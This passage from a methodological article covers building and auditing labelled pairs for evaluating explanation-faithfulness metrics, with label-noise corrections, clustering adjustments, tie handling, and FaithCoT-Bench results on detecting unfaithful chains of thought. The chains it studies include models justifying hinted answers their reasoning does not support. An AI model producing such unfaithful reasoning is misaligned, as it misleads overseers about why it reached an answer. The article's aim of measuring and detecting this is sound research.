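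### A 25-point margin in machine translation

Machine translation research faced a similar problem earlier. WMT, an annual machine-translation conference, tests automatic metrics of translation quality against human ratings on a 100-point scale. A single rating is unreliable, and collecting the 15 or more ratings per translation that the organisers wanted was too expensive. *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2019) describes the substitute that WMT introduced in 2017. From all the pairs of translations of the same source text, the organisers kept only those whose ratings were more than 25 points apart, because translations with closer ratings might have been equally good.

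The margin was 25 because the rating scale had marks at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, not because of any estimate of how often the labels would be wrong. In 2019 the rule kept about 572,000 of 1.53 million pairs, or 37 per cent. The share ranged from 21 per cent for English-to-Chinese to 56 per cent for Gujarati-to-English.

A fixed margin on individual ratings doesn't guarantee reliable labels. If the error in a single rating has a standard deviation of 20 points, two equally good translations will receive ratings more than 25 points apart about 38 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues reduced this risk by using ratings only from volunteers they knew to be reliable and paid workers who had passed quality checks. They regarded the pairs as a compromise and hoped to return to averages of 15 ratings. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that the 2018 and 2019 tests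 of individual translations relied on these pairs.

From 2020, WMT instead used expert translators, who mark individual errors and their severity. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, argue that a tie between two expert scores probably reflects a real tie in quality, so dropping it wastes information. Ties had also become common, making up 53 per cent of English–German pairs in the 2022 data. In most of those pairs, neither translation contained an error.

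Their small example shows how ignoring ties can rank the worse metric higher. Six translations have human scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, so it misorders only one of the 15 possible pairs. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and gets six pairs wrong because it gives different scores to the four translations that humans scored equally. Three of the measures that WMT had used ignore human ties, and all three give the second metric a perfect 1.0 and the first only 0.78.

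Deutsch and colleagues propose counting a metric as correct on a pair if it ranks the pair correctly or correctly treats it as tied. Many metrics almost never give exactly equal scores, so Deutsch and colleagues also choose, for each metric, how small a difference should count as a tie. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) argues that this method still treats slight and strong preferences alike, so small errors can flip the order of two similar translations. It proposes correlating the sizes of the differences instead.

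A margin makes sense for explanation pairs when the measurements are noisy, as it did for WMT in 2017. With better measurements, the builder can add pairs of equally faithful explanations, such as two loan notices that each name two factors that aren't inputs to the model. These pairs would reveal a metric that gives different scores to equally faithful explanations. Publishing the measured difference and the number of samples for every candidate pair, including the rejected ones, also helps because others can then apply a different margin or none.

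### Calibrating a cut-off on audited labels

The calculations so far cover only the errors the builder has modelled, so a margin needs the same kind of audit as a judge's stated confidence. The builder can sort the candidate pairs into bands by measured difference and check a random sample from each band with, say, several hundred new responses per edit.

The cut-off then depends on whether the target applies to each pair or to the whole set. Suppose 900 pairs have differences above 30 points and 99 per cent of their labels are right, while another 100 have differences of 20 to 30 points and only 80 per cent are right. Keeping all 1,000 gives a label error rate η of 2.9 per cent, which meets a limit of 5 per cent for the set. The set does not meet a per-pair limit of ε = 0.05, because each pair in the lower band has a 20 per cent chance of being labelled the wrong way round. A golden set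 as Chan and colleagues define it would have to leave out the lower band.

The audit also has sampling error. If 3 of 100 audited labels in a band are wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 7.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. If a builder tries many cut-offs and picks the one with the fewest errors, its true error rate is probably higher than the audited rate, because chance helps determine which cut-off has the fewest errors. Choosing the cut-off on half of the audited labels and estimating the error rate on the other half avoids this bias. The estimate may not hold for a new model or a different number of responses, because either can change how often a difference of a given size has the wrong sign.

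### Errors that no margin removes

More samples reduce chance error but not systematic error. Suppose deleting the missed payment from the loan file leaves a blank field, and the bank's model tends to approve incomplete files. The refusal rate would fall whether or not missed payments affect the model's decisions. After 5,000 runs the auditor would be almost certain that the fall is real, but it still wouldn't be evidence that the model uses missed payments.

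A stricter margin can even raise the label error rate. Suppose that 980 of 1,000 candidate pairs are labelled correctly and the other 20 are mislabelled because of an artefact that produces differences of 60 points. If only a tenth of the correctly labelled pairs have differences above 50 points, a 50-point margin keeps 98 of them and all 20 mislabelled pairs, so the error rate rises from 2 to 17 per cent.

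There is evidence of this kind of error in the parametric metric that FaithMATE uses. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues made models unlearn irrelevant knowledge in one control and text with shuffled words in another. Both controls produced substantial parametric faithfulness scores, so part of the score must come from the unlearning procedure and not from the particular knowledge in the chain of thought.

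A builder can run the same kind of control on edits. If blanking out a field that the bank's model never uses lowers the refusal rate by 40 points, then a 50-point fall after blanking out the missed payment is weak evidence that the payment mattered. The audit also needs a different method, such as replacing the missed payment with an on-time one, because more runs of the same deletion would only reproduce the same wrong labels.

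## Trading the number of pairs against the reliability of labels

A looser cut-off gives more pairs but also more wrong labels. Wrong labels pull a metric's score towards one half, while fewer pairs make the score less precise. A builder who has audited the labels at each cut-off can compare both effects on the same scale to see which cut-off gives the better estimate.

### The score on a set with wrong labels

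Let a be the metric's true accuracy on the pairs in a set, η the label error rate and m the accuracy the builder observes. The metric matches a label when both are right or both are wrong, so

m = a(1 − η) + (1 − a)η

Rearranging gives the true accuracy:

a = (m − η)/(1 − 2η)

The correction assumes the metric is as accurate on mislabelled pairs as on the others. It fails if the metric and the labels tend to be wrong on the same pairs. It also requires counting ties as half a success, because a tie counted as a failure scores zero whether the label is right or wrong.

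Wrong labels also limit the observed score of a perfect metric. With a = 1, the formula gives m = 1 − η, so a perfect metric scores 0.88 on a set where 12 per cent of the labels are wrong. Raising a metric's true accuracy from 0.90 to 1 would therefore raise its observed score by only 7.6 points. If a metric scores well above this limit, either the builder has overestimated η or the metric's errors coincide with some of the label errors. For example, a score of 0.91 on 2,000 such pairs would be about four standard errors above 0.88 and would give an impossible corrected accuracy of 1.04.

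### Four cut-offs compared

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the sampling error. With n independent pairs, the standard error of the corrected accuracy is

√[ m(1 − m)/n ] / (1 − 2η)

For a metric close to chance, n noisy pairs therefore carry about as much information as n(1 − 2η)² clean ones. At η = 0.25, four noisy pairs are equivalent to about one clean pair. The same factor appears in learning theory. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) bounds the number of labels needed to train a classifier, and the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

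Suppose a metric's true accuracy is 0.80 and a builder can choose among four cut-offs. The last column shows the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and sampling error, if the builder reports the observed score without correcting it.

| Pairs kept | η | Observed accuracy | n(1 − 2η)² | Standard error after correction | Typical error without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0.650 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.150 |
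| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.728 | 1,155 | 0.013 | 0.073 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.770 | 810 | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.794 | 384 | 0.021 | 0.021 |

If the builder knows η exactly, the set of 2,000 pairs gives the most precise estimate. If the builder doesn't know η and reports the raw score, the set of 400 is best, because the bias in the larger sets far outweighs their smaller sampling error.

The clean-pair figures are slightly too high for a metric this accurate. The 4,000 pairs give as much precision as about 700 clean pairs, and the 2,000 pairs give as much as about 930. The order of the first two sets doesn't change.

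A builder who only wants to know which of two metrics is better doesn't need to correct for wrong labels. They shrink the gap between the metrics by the factor 1 − 2η but don't reverse it. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows this for classifiers in general. Suppose the second metric has an accuracy of 0.77 and the two make their mistakes independently. The builder would then rank them in the wrong order about 4 per cent of the time with the 2,000 pairs, about 5 per cent with the 4,000 pairs, and about 16 per cent with the 400 nearly clean pairs. Insisting on very clean labels may therefore give a good estimate of each metric's accuracy but a poor ranking.

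### When η is itself an estimate

A small error in η changes the corrected accuracy by about (2a − 1)/(1 − 2η) times as much. For a metric with an accuracy of 0.80, an error of 2 points in η changes the corrected accuracy by 2.4 points in the set of 4,000 pairs and 1.3 points in the set of 1,000. For a metric at chance, the corrected accuracy stays at 0.5 whatever η is. If the audit gives only a range for η, the builder can report a range for the accuracy. For example, if η lies between 3 and 8 per cent, an observed score of 0.77 corresponds to a true accuracy between 0.79 and 0.82.

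Suppose an auditor who is never wrong checks a separate random sample of 200 labels at each cut-off. Once the uncertainty in η is included, the standard errors are 0.040, 0.022, 0.018 and 0.021, from the loosest cut-off to the strictest, so the set of 1,000 pairs is now the best.

A larger audit would favour the 2,000 pairs again only after about 950 checks, when the builder hardly needs the unaudited labels. Beyond about 640 checks, scoring the metric on the audited pairs alone is already more precise than correcting its score on the 1,000 pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found the same limit in practice. The paper took people's votes between chatbot responses as the truth and tested seven language models as cheap substitutes. None was accurate enough for its corrected verdicts to be more precise than the human votes alone, though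 a small model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

The builder can also use the audited pairs to avoid assuming that the metric's errors are unrelated to the labels' errors. The builder scores the metric on these pairs against the original labels and then against the auditor's, and adds the second score minus the first to the score on the full set. Lee and colleagues list this as the difference estimator. With 200 audited labels, its standard error on the 1,000 pairs would be about 0.021, compared with 0.018 for the formula. That increase seems acceptable, because builders can rarely be sure that the errors are independent. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula because it still works when the share of right answers differs between the audited examples and the test set. That advantage matters less here because the builder can audit a random sample of the set itself.

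### When the auditor can be wrong

Auditors of faithfulness labels make mistakes too, and correcting a score using their error estimates can make it less accurate. Suppose 5 per cent of the labels are wrong and the auditor independently misjudges 5 per cent of pairs. She will then disagree with 9.5 per cent of the labels. A builder who uses that figure as the error rate η will correct the observed score of 0.77 to 0.83, which is slightly further from the true 0.80 than the uncorrected score.

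The remedy is to correct the audit in the same way as the score. Let p be the share of labels that the auditor confirms, q₁ the probability that she confirms a right label, and q₀ the probability that she rejects a wrong one. Then

1 − η = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Lee and colleagues use this formula to correct the verdicts of a model judge. In the example, p is 0.905 and both q's are 0.95, so the formula gives the correct value of 0.95 for 1 − η. In their simulations, with 1,000 test items and 200 human-checked ones, intervals based on this correction contained the true value about 95 per cent of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few values of the true accuracy.

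A fallible auditor has to check many more labels than a perfect one. To estimate an η of 5 per cent to within 2 points, with 95 per cent confidence, a perfect auditor needs about 460 labels. An auditor who is wrong 5 per cent of the time needs about 1,020, and one who is wrong 10 per cent of the time needs about 1,810. These figures assume that the builder knows the auditor's error rate exactly. A builder who doesn't must estimate it by testing the auditor on pairs whose order is known, such as those from a model with a planted cause. For the auditor with a 5 per cent error rate, the smallest combined total is about 1,700 audited labels and 1,140 test pairs.

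Most of the test pairs should be correctly labelled, because when 95 per cent of the labels in a set are correct, even a small tendency to reject correct labels produces many false alarms. The allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive would put roughly ten correctly labelled pairs in the test for each mislabelled one. They suggest setting the ratio with a pilot of as few as ten examples of each kind.

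They assume that people, who serve as the test pairs in their study, are never wrong, and that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both sets of data. The second assumption is doubtful for explanation pairs, because an auditor may well find a planted cause easier to recognise than a natural one.

If these numbers cannot be obtained, a stricter cut-off is safer. It leaves less to correct, so a poor estimate of η matters less.

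### New pairs or more labels on old ones

A builder with money left can label new pairs or label the old ones again and take a majority vote. If new pairs cost nothing to create, labeling them first is usually better for ranking metrics, though most people would probably start by cleaning up the old labels.

Suppose each label is right 75 per cent of the time and the builder can collect 6,000 labels. Putting one label on each of 6,000 pairs gives as much information as 1,500 pairs with error-free labels. Putting three labels on each of 2,000 pairs raises the accuracy of the majority label to 84 per cent, but gives only as much information as about 945 pairs with error-free labels.

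Dorner and Hardt prove that one label per item is best for finding the better of two binary classifiers, if the budget is large enough. A metric that picks the more faithful explanation in each pair is such a classifier. With three labels per pair, a majority vote multiplies the expected gap between the metrics by 1 + 2q(1 − q), where q is the accuracy of a single label. This is at most 1.5. Using those labels on three times as many pairs helps more, because it reduces the sampling error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies, gaps and smaller budgets, and found no case in which repeated labels did better.

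They name three exceptions, and all of them matter for explanation pairs:

- The builder wants each metric's accuracy and not just the ranking. Single labels leave a larger bias, so the builder then has to know η.
- Label errors favour the worse metric. More pairs with the same bias can make the builder more confident in the wrong winner.
- New items are expensive.

The most common problem is probably the cost of new pairs, because each one may need new outputs, explanations and experiments. If single labels are right 75 per cent of the time, three labels per pair are better than one when creating a pair costs more than about 1.25 times as much as labelling it once. If single labels are right 90 per cent of the time, creating a pair has to cost more than about four times as much as labelling it once for three labels to be better.

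Repeated labelling is cheaper if the builder asks for a third label only when the first two disagree. If labels are 75 per cent accurate, this gives the same majority label as always collecting three, but uses only 2.4 labels per pair on average. Repeated labelling is then worthwhile if creating a pair costs at least about half as much as a single label. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tests a more general method, which adds labels to an image until the estimated confidence reaches a threshold. The method labelled about 50 per cent more images on the same budget in one simulation and 23 per cent more in another.

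All of this assumes that errors in repeated labels are independent, but errors from a single model judge are correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had language models rate the same items ten times. On one benchmark, the ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, depending on the model and the prompt. Even for the least correlated model, an unlimited number of ratings would have carried less information than two independent ones. A builder who wants a second opinion should use a different judge or, better, different evidence.

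New responses from the model under study are more useful because their random errors are independent. Karvonen and colleagues drew 30 responses for each rate in their evaluation data but only 10 in their training data, where wrong labels do less harm. The training investigations also used fewer experiments and a single judge reading, so each of the 28,330 cost about $0.90, less than half as much as an evaluation investigation.

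### Several pairs from one prompt

The calculations so far treat every pair as an independent observation, but pairs from the same prompt or investigation usually aren't independent. If a metric scores one explanation of a loan refusal wrongly because the applicant's file is unusual, it will probably score other explanations of the same refusal wrongly too.

The usual adjustment divides the number of items by the design effect,

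1 + (b − 1)ρ

where b is the average number of items in a group. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups. It is 0 if items from one group are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if they always give the same result. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the formula is still a reasonable approximation when groups differ in size.

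The adjustment can be large. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Models tended to get all the questions on a rule right or all of them wrong, with ρ around 0.9. The design effect is therefore about 40, and the benchmark is equivalent to roughly 130 independent questions. For a model with 75 per cent accuracy, the confidence interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points, which makes the three leading models statistically indistinguishable.

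A weaker correlation still matters if the groups are large. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, has 2,400 answers, about 20 for each prompt. Although ρ is only 0.258, these answers carry only as much information as 407 independent ones. But *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that accounting for grouping by prompt barely changed the errors on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots, because users rarely submit the same prompt twice.

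The 4,433 unfiltered claims from Karvonen and colleagues average about 3.1 per investigation. If ρ were 0.3, they would be worth about 2,700 independent claims. The real number could be higher because each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims. A predictor that expects no effect from any edit in an investigation will therefore get about half of its claims right, which should lower ρ.

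Builders also have to decide what counts as a group. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the answer depends on the sampling or treatment assignment, and that correlation between items is not a sufficient reason to adjust for clustering. If a builder draws prompts at random and makes several pairs from each, the prompt is the natural group, though the group may need to be broader. Many WildChat prompts come from automated services that reuse a template, and Karvonen and colleagues keep up to five prompts that share their first 100 characters. Five investigations of one template are unlikely to be independent, so grouping them would be safer.

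### Resampling whole groups

A bootstrap gives a confidence interval without an estimate of ρ. The builder draws groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set, then recomputes the corrected accuracy on all their pairs, counting a group twice if it was drawn twice. The builder repeats this several thousand times and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval. *Who Gets Named* uses 10,000 draws of whole prompts. If η comes from an audit, the builder should also resample the audited groups in the same way in each repetition, so that the interval includes the uncertainty in η.

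Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that does the same job for a plain average. To compare two metrics, let d be the difference between their scores on one pair (1, 0 or −1 if there are no ties) and d̄ the average difference. The standard error of d̄ is

(1/n) √[ Σ over groups ( Σ within the group (d − d̄) )² ]

Miller found that, on real benchmarks, standard errors that accounted for groups of items were 1.1 to 3 times the usual ones. A ratio of 3 is equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the items.

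Comparing the metrics pair by pair is important because two metrics often do poorly on the same prompts, and subtracting their scores on each pair cancels that shared difficulty. Multiplying the variance by a design effect estimated from one metric's scores would ignore this cancellation and could make a real difference between the metrics look like noise. The design effect is also only an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns against putting the reduced sample size into an exact formula for proportions and recommends a model that includes the correlation.

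### Choosing a threshold from a pilot

A builder can estimate most of these quantities from a pilot before paying for the full set:

1. Decide whether the set is for ranking metrics or for measuring their accuracy.
2. Draw a random sample of groups from the candidate pool and label every pair in them, without applying a cut-off.
3. Audit about 100 random labels in each band of measured difference or stated confidence, and correct the results for the auditor's own errors. At an error rate of 19 per cent, 100 perfect checks give a standard error of 4 points.
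4. For each possible cut-off, estimate how many pairs the full pool would supply, their η and their design effect.
5. For a ranking, choose the cut-off with the largest n(1 − 2η)² after dividing n by the design effect. For accuracy, choose the one with the smallest standard error once the planned audit is included. If there will be no audit, choose the strictest cut-off that leaves enough pairs.
6. Fix the cut-off, build the set, and audit a fresh random sample of the labels it accepts.

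When the goal is a ranking, step 5 has a shortcut. The builder starts with the clearest pairs and adds the next small band if its error rate is below 0.25 + η/2, where η is the error rate of the pairs already in the set. In the four-threshold example, going from 1,000 to 2,000 pairs adds a band in which 19 per cent of the labels are wrong. The limit is 27.5 per cent, so the band is worth adding, though many builders would reject one with that many wrong labels. The next 2,000 pairs have an error rate of 38 per cent, above the limit of 31 per cent, so the builder should stop at 2,000 pairs.

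The pilot may not identify a single best cut-off. Huang and colleagues randomly split their payment records in half 400 times. Each time, they used one half to choose the thresholds that gave the highest purity while keeping at least 80 per cent of the records, then scored those thresholds on the other half. They ended up with 16 settings, and the most common was chosen only a third of the time. The choice made little difference, because purity averaged 96.93 per cent on the half used for choosing and 96.79 per cent on the other. When several cut-offs perform this similarly, the builder may as well choose the one whose labels are easiest to audit.

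A builder who knows the error rate in each band can use all the pairs without choosing a cut-off. The builder corrects the metric's accuracy in each band separately, then averages the results with weights of n(1 − 2η)². In the example, all 4,000 pairs would then carry as much information as about 1,310 clean ones, compared with 1,155 for the best single cut-off. This works only if the metric is about equally accurate in every band, which the builder can check by comparing the corrected accuracies.

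## Reading results from a selected set

A threshold that removes the hard pairs can change which metric scores highest, even if every remaining label is right. Suppose half the pairs in an auditor's candidate pool are easy and half are hard. Metric A ranks 95 per cent of the easy pairs and 55 per cent of the hard pairs correctly, while metric B ranks 88 per cent of the easy pairs and 70 per cent of the hard pairs correctly.

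| Pairs in the set | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 77 per cent easy | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Half easy, half hard | 0.75 | 0.79 |

A comes first whenever more than about 68 per cent of the pairs are easy. In the earlier example, keeping only the pairs on which three metrics agree raised the share of easy pairs from 50 to 77 per cent, enough to reverse the ranking. A larger set doesn't correct this. On 1,000 easy pairs, A's lead of 7 points is more than five standard errors, so the auditor would be almost certain of a ranking that is wrong for the pool. The theorem from Chan and colleagues leaves out this error, which comes from unrepresentative pairs.

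An auditor who has kept some hard pairs can reweight the results to match the pool. With 900 easy pairs and 100 hard ones, the raw scores are 0.91 for A and 0.86 for B. Giving each kind half the weight recovers, on average, the pool scores of 0.75 for A and 0.79 for B. But the 4-point difference then has a standard error of about 3.4 points, because the 100 hard pairs carry half the weight. With 500 of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.7 points. Reweighting cannot correct the results if the threshold removed every hard pair.

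Keeping the hard pairs can still give the wrong ranking if too many of their labels are wrong. If 20 per cent of the hard labels are wrong, B's lead on hard pairs shrinks from 15 points to 9. If more than about 27 per cent are wrong, the lead shrinks below 7 points and A comes first even on the whole pool. Wrong labels shrink a gap without reversing it only when they are equally common among easy and hard pairs, so the auditor should correct for them in each band separately before averaging.

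### Chains with right and wrong answers

Real metrics do seem to perform differently on different kinds of case. Angdembay and colleagues split the chains of thought in FaithCoT-Bench by whether the final answer was right, and measured how well several methods separated faithful from unfaithful chains in each half:

- Step removal deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the probability of the model's answer. A larger change is meant to indicate a more faithful chain.
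- Prefix instability measures how much the model's answer probabilities move as each step is added.
- Step support counts the steps that a separate language model finds unsupported by the question and the earlier steps.
- A model judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the question and the chain and gives an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100.

The table gives the AUROC of each method with its 95 per cent interval.

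| Method | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step removal, reversed | 0.530 (0.462–0.598) | 0.667 (0.592–0.736) |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.481 (0.408–0.549) | 0.659 (0.588–0.730) |
| Step support | 0.541 (0.476–0.608) | 0.626 (0.556–0.696) |
| Model judge | 0.679 (0.633–0.721) | 0.830 (0.786–0.872) |

The three metrics perform somewhat above chance on right answers but not clearly above chance on wrong ones. The judge outperforms them on both but also does worse on wrong answers. The difference in performance between right and wrong answers is statistically significant for every method except step support.

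"Reversed" means the table treats a high score as a sign of unfaithfulness. Used as intended, step removal has an AUROC of 0.349 over both halves, well below chance. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can often recover its answer after losing a step, so its chain gets a low score. A model arguing for an answer it was given may depend more on the text. The average scores fit this account, at 0.230 for faithful chains with right answers and between 0.371 and 0.405 for the other three groups.

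A method's overall score therefore depends on how many right-answer and wrong-answer chains the set contains. A metric that only identified wrong answers, and did so perfectly, would have an AUROC of 0.696 over both halves, higher than any of the three metrics, because the annotators called more of the wrong-answer chains unfaithful. Within either half alone, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5.

The share of unfaithful chains that have wrong answers depends on the version of the benchmark. It is 69 per cent in the May 2026 release, but 52 per cent according to the counts in the benchmark's paper. From those counts, we calculate that predicting unfaithfulness only from whether the answer is wrong would give an AUROC of about 0.70 on the release and 0.64 on the paper's earlier labels.

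The drop on wrong answers may reflect the labels as much as the methods. If the annotators were less reliable on wrong answers, every method would look worse there. Label errors large enough to explain the judge's whole drop would put both step removal and prefix instability at about 0.59 on wrong answers. That is inside the interval for step removal but outside the one for prefix instability. The errors would also have to be very common, for example 23 per cent of the labels in each group if the right-answer labels were perfect. Noisy labels could explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

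The mix of subjects also has a small effect. Biomedical questions account for 29 per cent of the wrong-answer chains but only 1.5 per cent of the right-answer ones, and leaving them out reduces the judge's drop from 0.152 to 0.140.

### When the documentation and the data disagree

An analysis like this depends on knowing which chains had wrong answers, but the benchmark's documentation swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. The release gives each chain one of four codes, which show whether the chain is faithful and whether its answer is right. The documentation listed codes 3 and 4 as wrong answers, but Angdembay and colleagues compared the codes with the answers stored in the release and found that 785 of the 789 chains with those codes had right answers. The accuracy figures in the benchmark's paper also matched the data only when the codes were read the corrected way. The maintainers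 fixed the documentation on 27 July 2026, after a report on the project's public issue tracker on 9 July.

Someone who trusted the documentation would have wrongly concluded that the metrics work on incorrect answers and fail on correct ones. The overall scores would not have revealed the mistake, because the documentation gave the correct codes for faithful and unfaithful. The easiest protection is to recompute a published figure, such as a model's accuracy, from the raw labels before splitting the results.

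### Errors that the labels and the metric share

A metric gets credit for being wrong whenever the label is wrong in the same direction. Let e be the metric's error rate, η the label error rate and c the share of pairs on which both are wrong. The metric's observed score is

m = 1 − e − η + 2c

Earlier calculations assumed that the two kinds of error are independent, so c = eη. The next table gives the results without that assumption when 12 per cent of the labels are wrong.

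| Metric | True accuracy | Observed score |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Errors independent of the labels' errors | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Wrong on half of the mislabelled pairs | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Wrong on all of the mislabelled pairs | 0.80 | 0.92 |

The metric in the last row scores higher than a perfect metric, so readers can tell that something is wrong. The third row is more likely to mislead them, because correcting for label errors gives a believable 0.89 for a metric whose true accuracy is 0.80.

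The metric and the labels share errors when they come from the same procedure, for example when both are produced by blanking out fields in a loan file. They also share errors when one language model acts as the simulator for both, because a misreading of an explanation affects both the label and the metric's score.

FaithCoT-Bench's release includes step-removal scores alongside the human labels, so it is easy to use the scores as a stand-in for the labels. Angdembay and colleagues found a signal that correlated at 0.87 with the scores but performed at chance against the labels. A researcher who relied on the scores would have reported that the signal worked very well.

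A shared procedure can also lower a metric's score. Angdembay and colleagues built a second set from mathematics problems, taking genuine chains from problems the model had solved unaided and unfaithful chains from problems it had got wrong until a hint supplied the answer. Step removal again tended to rank the unfaithful chains as more faithful than the genuine ones, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But a model that can solve a problem unaided can also recover from a missing step, so this selection made the result likely. They accept that the result supports their account of what step removal measures but is not independent evidence against the metric.

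The builder should label pairs with a different kind of evidence from the one the metric uses or, if that isn't possible, report the related metrics separately. When models from one family fill two roles, changing the model in one role is a useful check. Karvonen and colleagues used versions of Claude Opus both to produce claims and to predict whether they were true, so they repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini. GPT-5.5 predicted slightly better than Opus from the conversation alone, so there is little sign that Opus benefited from judging claims from its own model family. All the trained models improved on a test of whether their explanations named the right trigger, but Karvonen and colleagues call this evaluation somewhat circular because the same pipeline produced both the training data and the answers.

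### Surface cues

A label can also be visible in the text. If unfaithful explanations are usually longer, a metric can score well by measuring length.

Step support was confounded by length on the right-answer chains, because it counts unsupported steps and long chains have more steps to count. Across the full labelled set, the number of steps alone had an AUROC of 0.620 on right answers. When Angdembay and colleagues divided the unsupported steps by the total steps, step support's AUROC fell to 0.528, which is not clearly above chance. Step removal passed the same kind of check, with its AUROC falling only from 0.667 to 0.643 after they controlled for length.

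A more general test is to train a simple classifier on the text of the explanations and score it on held-out prompts. The classifier gets no information about the model's behaviour, such as output probabilities, internal activity or results from edited inputs. If it does better than chance, a metric has to beat its score before anyone can credit the metric with using the model's behaviour.

The test is also worth running on the question alone. On the set of mathematics problems, a classifier that used the model's internal activity over the whole chain reached an AUROC of 0.752 for Llama and 0.835 for Qwen. With only the question, such a classifier still reached 0.646 and 0.664, because the unfaithful chains came from problems that the model had at first got wrong. For Qwen, a classifier that used only the text reached 0.751, so much of the 0.835 could be reached without access to the model.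 Pairing explanations of the same output would remove the difference in difficulty, but not the differences in wording.

Like Shen and colleagues' annotators, the model judge that did best on FaithCoT-Bench had access only to the text, not to the behaviour of the model being evaluated. Its overall AUROC of 0.782 still beat every metric that used that model's probabilities. The benchmark is therefore poorly suited to showing that a metric detects anything a reader would miss.

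Karvonen and colleagues' conversation-only baseline serves the same purpose. One tool's descriptions contained clues supporting the claim for 47 per cent of the true claims they examined and 30 per cent of the false ones. The conversation alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.77, and adding the clues improved that by 0.001. The clues alone gave 0.60, which would look like modest success without the baseline.

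Labels that pass a test for surface cues may still be bad. In another experiment, Angdembay and colleagues told models to justify a given answer and compared the results with chains in which the models had solved the problem themselves. Simple features of style barely separated the two kinds for five of the seven models, while classifiers using internal activity separated them for all seven. But the Llama and Qwen classifiers showed no reliable transfer to the chains that people had labelled. A classifier trained on Llama's hinted chains transferred only weakly to the wrong-answer chains, with an average AUROC of 0.616.

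### Ties and yes-or-no metrics

Some metrics only pass or fail an explanation, so they often give both explanations in a pair the same result. How the builder counts these ties can affect the overall outcome more than what the metric measures does.

Suppose a yes-or-no metric passes 10 per cent of the more faithful explanations and 3 per cent of the less faithful ones, independently. It ranks the more faithful explanation higher in 9.7 per cent of pairs (0.10 × 0.97) and the less faithful one higher in 2.7 per cent (0.90 × 0.03). The other 87.6 per cent are ties.

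| How ties count | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| As failures | 9.7 |
| As half a success | 53.5 |
| Left out | 78 |

All three scores describe the same metric. It is right more than three times as often as it is wrong, but the first score makes it look worse than guessing. The last score makes it look better than comprehensiveness did in Chan and colleagues' tests, even though it ties on most pairs. Adding a tiny random number to every result would break the ties and raise the first score to about 53.5 per cent without adding any information.

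When ties count as failures, a yes-or-no metric that passes a share r of all explanations, whether or not they are faithful, scores r(1 − r). This is never more than 25 per cent, so 50 per cent is also the wrong baseline.

This changes how we should read the 8 per cent that Chan and colleagues reported, and considered unacceptably low, for the metric that removes the top word and checks whether the class changes. The metric would score 8 per cent if it passed 8 per cent of the computed explanations and none of the random ones, and it would then never rank a random explanation above a computed one. It would also score 8 per cent if it passed about 9 per cent of both, which would make it useless. If ties counted as half a success, these two cases would score about 54 and 50 per cent. We can't distinguish them from the published figure, because it doesn't show how often the metric ranked the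 random explanation higher. In either case the metric ties on most pairs, which is a good enough reason for an auditor to choose another one.

In the first version of their paper (2025), Zaman and Srivastava compared continuous and yes-or-no versions of the four metrics that damage a chain of thought. The yes-or-no versions record only whether the answer changes. The continuous versions scored higher for all four metrics on all four tasks. With Qwen on FactCheck, for example, Filler Tokens scored 0.008 in the yes-or-no version and 0.824 in the continuous one, and Adding Mistakes scored 0.074 and 0.493.

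They conclude that continuous metrics are more diagnostic, but these results count ties as failures, so much of the increase must come from having fewer ties. If a yes-or-no metric prefers the right explanation in a share w of pairs, counting ties as half a success would give it at most 0.5 + w/2. Only 7 of the 16 continuous scores are above that ceiling. For Filler Tokens on FactCheck the ceiling is 0.504, so the continuous version is clearly better. For Adding Mistakes it is 0.537, so the yes-or-no version might have been better. Continuous scores probably do help in general, since a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.60 is informative even if the answer stays the same, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit.

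Publishing the shares of right preferences, wrong preferences and ties lets readers apply whichever rule they need.

### What to report

The most useful table gives each metric's results by band of measured difference, with the number of pairs and the estimated label error rate in each band. Readers can then see whether the ranking of metrics changes as the pairs get harder, and can reweight the bands to suit another pool. With about 100 pairs in a band, each score has a standard error of nearly 5 points, which is too large for close comparisons. The standard error is larger still if the pairs are related, which resampling by group can show.

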